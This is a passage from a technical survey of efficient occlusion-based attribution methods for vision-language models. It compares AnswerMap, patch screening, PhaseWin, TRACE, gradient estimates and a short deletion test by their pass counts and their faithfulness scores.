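Suppose the photograph of the bus stop is divided into a 3-by-3 grid, the query is "a sign with the number 47", and the sign is in the top centre cell. If p is 0.95 for the top row and the centre column and 0.05 for the other strips, the top centre cell gets 0.90 and no other cell gets more than 0.05. This takes six passes, compared with ten for occlusion.

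Because each strip appears alone, a second copy of the evidence can't hide the effect of the first, as it does under occlusion. But multiplying row values by column values can produce false peaks. If one sign is in the top left corner and another is in the bottom right, two rows and two columns get high values. The map then has four peaks, two of them over corners that contain no sign. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this limit. Three signs in different rows and columns would produce nine peaks. The experimenter can check a suspicious peak by showing the model that cell alone, which takes one pass per peak.

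The model also answers a different question about the strips from the one the user asked, so the map doesn't directly measure what changed the answer. If a model says "Yes" to every question about bus stops, the map may still highlight the sign, because the model can recognise it when asked. *AnswerMap* tested whether the map's highest value predicts that an answer needed the image, and got an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. The map's strong deletion-test results show that its top cells often matter, but the experimenter has to hide them to check whether they affected a particular answer.

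Adding strips doesn't always improve the map. On 296 photographs, its NSS, which measures agreement with the model's pointing, rose from 0.75 with K = 2 to 1.46 with K = 6, then fell to 1.14 with K = 8 and 0.22 with K = 40. Very thin strips probably cut objects into pieces that the model can't recognise.

Multiplying a 3-by-3 map by a 5-by-5 map gave an NSS of 1.50 with 16 passes. The boundaries of the two grids fall in different places, so together they divide the image into seven parts in each direction. Deleting the top cells of the combined map changed 52.3% of TextVQA answers, about the same as the 53.4% for the 8-by-8 map, so combining the grids improves pointing but not deletion. The combined map can't remove the false peaks because it is still a row profile multiplied by a column profile.

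The researchers ran the method on the closed model GPT-6-sol with the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". An 8-by-8 map made with 16 calls covered two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids, which took 58 calls, narrowed the map to the truck in the query. These are example pictures without accuracy figures, so they show that the method runs on a closed model but not how well it works. The model also has to accept long, thin images.

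If an API vendor charges by image size, using strips could reduce the cost by more than it reduces the number of calls. The sixteen strips of an 8-by-8 grid contain as many pixels as two whole images, while occlusion sends 65 whole images. On the A100, the smaller size saved little time per call, since a strip took 0.026 seconds and a whole image took 0.028.

### Screening patches before measuring them

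Some experiments test each patch many times. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that outline structures such as skin lesions, not VLMs. Its method replaces each patch with pieces of other images from the same dataset, so that the result stays close to a normal medical image. Because any one piece may itself affect the output, the method averages the results from 50 pieces. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so testing them all would take 51,200 passes.

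Screening each patch with three replacements first reduces the number of inferences. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the three replacements changes the score by at least 0.02, the patch gets an effect of zero. Otherwise, it gets the full 50 replacements. If a tenth of the patches pass the screening, the total falls to about 8,200 inferences, less than a sixth of the original number.

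Screening reduces the number of passes when the experimenter wants to compare fills. Testing 64 patches with five fills takes 321 passes, including one on the full image. Testing every patch with one fill, and then only the 16 patches with the largest effects with the other four, takes 129, again including the full image. Screening saves nothing in ordinary VLM occlusion, which already uses one pass per patch.

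Cutting inferences this way loses patches with weak or redundant effects. When the photograph has two bus signs, hiding either one lowers the probability of "47" by only 0.01. A threshold of 0.02 would remove both signs from the map, and measuring the remaining patches more carefully wouldn't bring them back.

An experimenter can also screen large areas before small ones. Hiding 16 blocks of four cells each, then testing the single cells in the four blocks with the largest effects, takes 33 passes instead of 65. This can find two redundant signs in the same block. It can also miss evidence when one cell in a block supports the answer and another counts against it, because their effects may cancel.

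### Shortening the greedy search

Greedy search rescores every remaining region at every step, including regions that have no chance of being chosen next. Reusing old scores would save inferences, and it would be safe if a region's gain could only shrink as the search goes on. An old score would then be an upper limit on the region's current gain, and the search could skip any region whose old score was below the current best.

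Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that gains don't behave this way when the objective combines sufficiency and necessity, except in the simple case where the effects of regions just add up. The reason is a symmetry in the objective. For EAGLE's version,

F(S) = s(S) + 1 − s(V without S),

the value for any set and the value for the rest of the image always sum to 2. It follows that a region's gain is the same whether the search adds it first or last. If the gain can never rise along the way but must end where it started, it can't fall either. In the earlier example, each bus sign gained 0.85 under this objective whether it came first or second, and each digit gained 0.80. With more regions, the gain can rise and fall in between, so a search that relies on old scores may skip a region that has become important.

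#### Ranking from both ends

In *Less is More*, Chen and colleagues use the scores from each step twice, to fill the ranking from both ends toward the middle. The search scores all unranked regions and gives the best one the next place from the front. It then takes the eight regions with the lowest scores, tests each together with the regions already at the back, and gives the worst one the next place from the back.

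For 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225. For 64 regions, the same steps take 1,296 instead of 2,080. Chen and colleagues report that the search runs 1.6 times as fast as the ordinary one, but the number of evaluations still grows with the square of the number of regions.

The risk is that a region sent to the back of the ranking can't leave it. If the objective rewards only sufficiency, the 7 on the bus sign looks worthless until the search has picked the 4, so the search might send the 7 to the back too early. Chen and colleagues' objective also rewards regions whose removal does damage, which makes this mistake less likely.

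#### Phases and windows

PhaseWin reuses old scores more aggressively and checks only the most promising ones. It works in phases:

1. Score every remaining region alongside those already chosen, and accept the best one.
2. Compare the other gains with the gain of that region. Keep regions with a similar gain for this phase, postpone those with a smaller gain, and discard those with almost none.
3. Put up to 16 of the kept regions in a window and rescore only the leading ones. Accept a region if its new gain is still large enough.
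4. When the new gains fall too far below the reference, end the phase and score all the remaining regions again.

Gu and colleagues tested this on captions of 275 photographs, with up to 64 regions per image. The table includes RISE, which averages over random masks.

| Model | Method | Passes | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Greedy search | 4,169 | 0.641 | 0.437 |
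| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | PhaseWin | 1,413 | 0.635 | 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | RISE | 5,000 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Greedy search | 2,932 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | PhaseWin | 1,402 | 0.616 | 0.447 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | RISE | 5,000 | 0.554 | 0.502 |

Greedy search needed fewer passes on the 7B model because the researchers divided its images differently, which gave fewer regions. PhaseWin cut the number of passes by two thirds on the smaller model and by half on the larger one, while keeping about 80–90% of greedy search's lead over RISE. That is a good tradeoff for someone who needs a full ranking, but testing combinations this way still takes 1,413 passes, 22 times as many as a single-patch map needs.

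The saving also varies a lot between models. With 50 regions, PhaseWin cut passes from 2,549 to 537 for Grounding DINO, an object detector, and insertion fell from 0.520 to 0.479. For Florence-2, a VLM that writes its detections as text, it cut passes only from 2,548 to 2,184, and insertion barely changed. Gu and colleagues link the smaller saving to gains that shrink less regularly as the search adds regions.

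Tests on image classifiers suggest that PhaseWin falls further short of greedy search when the model is wrong. It kept 95% of greedy search's insertion area when the classifier was right, 93% when explaining a wrong class that the classifier had chosen, and 87% when looking for evidence of the correct class that the classifier had missed. In about 13% of the classification images, early scores were a poor guide to later ones. Without those images, PhaseWin was within 2% of greedy search. The researchers saw no such cases in the caption test, so it is unclear whether VLM errors would cause the same problem.

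#### Starting from a good set

A greedy search can also go wrong at its first step. To avoid this, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which searches for a whole set of regions before ranking any of them. TRACE draws random masks that each show exactly k regions and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then makes the regions in those masks more likely to appear in the next round. After several rounds, it returns the best mask it has found.

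This can find both digits even if neither affects the score alone. With k = 8 and 64 regions, one random mask in 72 contains both digits. Such a mask gets a high score, so both digits are more likely to be selected in later rounds.

To produce a full ranking, the software orders the regions in the best mask, keeps enough of them to reach 80% of the mask's score, and continues with greedy search or PhaseWin. On yes/no questions about whether an object is present, this reduced greedy search on Qwen2.5-VL 3B from about 4,150 passes to 3,980 and raised insertion from 0.931 to 0.935. It reduced PhaseWin from 2,240 passes to 2,100 and raised insertion from 0.925 to 0.930. Starting from a good set improves the ranking slightly but hardly reduces the number of passes.

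An experimenter who needs only the set of regions, not their ranking, can cut the number of inferences further. Gu and colleagues applied one mask for each of 270 hallucinated answers from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which corrected 255 of them. Finding and applying the mask took an average of 15.8 seconds per question. These corrections show that the method can find a set of regions that leads to the right answer, but they don't show what caused the wrong one. The experimenter also has to choose k in advance, and the random draws can give a different set on each run.

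An attention or gradient map could narrow a greedy search to the highest-scoring cells. Ranking only the top 16 cells takes 136 evaluations, compared with 2,080 for all 64. The search would compare combinations within those 16 cells, but it would miss any evidence outside them.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

The first-order approximation that Liang and colleagues use to justify small masks can also estimate the ablation results themselves. If δ_i is the change in the pixels that covering patch i would cause, then for small changes

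effect(i) = s(V) − s(V without i) ≈ −⟨∇s(I), δ_i⟩,

where ∇s(I) is the gradient of the answer score for the original image I. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient, and the 64 estimates then need only simple arithmetic. Researchers use the same idea to speed up activation patching, under the name attribution patching.

Covering a patch is usually a large change, so the gradient can misestimate its effect. Suppose the model reads the bus sign equally well until the sign has faded by half, and beyond that cannot read it. At full visibility the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, even though hiding the sign reverses the answer.

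The estimate for a group of patches is the sum of the separate estimates, so it would be too small for the two bus signs and too large for the two digits, just as the sum of their single-patch effects is. Second derivatives could add the interactions between pairs, but each calculation gives only one patch's interactions with all the others. An 8-by-8 grid would need 64 of these calculations, each taking more computation than an ordinary gradient.

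The approximation is better used to choose which patches to test. The experimenter can run real ablations on the ten patches with the largest estimates and on ten random ones, which takes 21 passes, including one on the full image. If the estimates are close to the measured effects in both groups, that is some reason to trust the rest of the map. The approximation requires the model's weights, so it doesn't help with a closed model.

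### A cheap map followed by a short test

A few ablations can also test an internal map, as supporters of read-outs propose. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a map from attention weights and value vectors and checks it with deletion and insertion tests. Making the map takes about a quarter of a second, even when it covers every token of the answer.

Their map is designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The visual token for a bus sign may influence a word in the reasoning, and that word may influence the answer. Let W contain the direct contribution of every token to every later token, and let γ be a weight that controls how much longer routes count. The method adds up the routes of every length:

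R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I,

where I is now the identity matrix. Suppose γ is 1, the sign contributes 0.05 to the answer directly and 0.5 to a word in the reasoning, and that word contributes 0.4 to the answer. The sign's total is then 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.

The choice of map strongly affects the test that follows. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the key evidence is an officer's cap. A map of direct contributions ranked the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd. Hiding the top quarter of the patches would have left the cap visible with either of the first two maps. When Yuan and colleagues left out the indirect routes and tested only the ranking of image tokens, insertion fell from 0.631 to 0.578 and deletion rose from 0.327 to 0.362.

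For an 8-by-8 grid, 20 passes are enough for a useful test:

1. Score the answer on the full image and on a blank one (2 passes).
2. Hide the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cells of the map (5 passes).
3. Show only those cells (5 passes).
4. Hide random groups of the same sizes (5 passes).
5. Hide the other 48 cells, 16 at a time (3 passes).

On the 4B model, this takes about 0.6 seconds per image including an attention map, or 1.7 GPU-hours for 10,000 images. If the answer changes on the blank image and the random groups have little effect, the results for the top 16 cells suggest the following:

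| Top cells hidden | Only top cells shown | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fails | Answer survives | The map has found the evidence |
| Answer survives | Answer survives | There is other evidence elsewhere |
| Answer fails | Answer fails | The answer also needs something elsewhere |
| Answer survives | Answer fails | The map has missed the evidence |

Step 5 is needed because testing only the top cells can't locate a region that the map didn't rank highly. Suppose the map ranks the sign on the pole first and the sign on the shelter 60th. The answer stays the same whether the top 16 cells are hidden or are the only ones shown, so the experimenter knows there is more evidence elsewhere. To find it, the experimenter hides the other cells in groups of 16, each together with the top 16. This takes three more passes, and the answer changes when the group contains the second sign. If the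 top 16 cells weren't hidden too, the sign on the pole would stay visible and the answer wouldn't change.

Even this can miss evidence if two redundant signs both rank low and fall in different groups, because hiding either group leaves one sign visible. The experimenter would see from the final row of the table that the map had missed something, but would still have to search combinations of groups to find it.

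### The savings side by side

The table uses 64 cells. Times are based on the constant time per pass given at the start, except that AnswerMap's time is measured and the gradient estimate uses the time for gradient relevancy. The counts for PhaseWin and TRACE come from the tests on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which used different questions, so small differences between the counts mean little.

| Method | Passes per image | GPU-hours for 10,000 images | Access needed | What it measures | Combined effects |
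|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-patch occlusion | 65 | 5 | Answer probabilities | Necessity | No |
| AnswerMap | 16 | 1.1 | First-token probabilities | Whether a strip alone shows the queried thing | No |
| Screening, then five fills | 129 | 10 | Answer probabilities | Necessity | No |
| Greedy search, two-sided | 4,160 | 320 | Answer probabilities | Necessity and sufficiency | Yes, along one search path |
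| Greedy search from both ends | 2,592 | 199 | Answer probabilities | Necessity and sufficiency | Yes, along one search path |
| PhaseWin | 1,413 | 109 | Answer probabilities | Necessity and sufficiency | Yes, with some regions skipped |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 3,980 | 306 | Answer probabilities | Mainly sufficiency at the start | Yes, including the starting set |
| Gradient estimate | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.5 | Weights | Estimated necessity | No |
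| Attention map and 20-pass test | 21 | 1.7 | Weights | Necessity and sufficiency of groups | Only for the groups tested |

The methods that need fewer inferences than single-patch occlusion either ignore combinations of patches or test only a few. An auditor who has the model's weights can still audit a large collection by running the 20-pass test on every image and the full PhaseWin search only on those with unclear results. If 500 of 10,000 images needed PhaseWin, the two stages would take about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 109 for running PhaseWin on every image.
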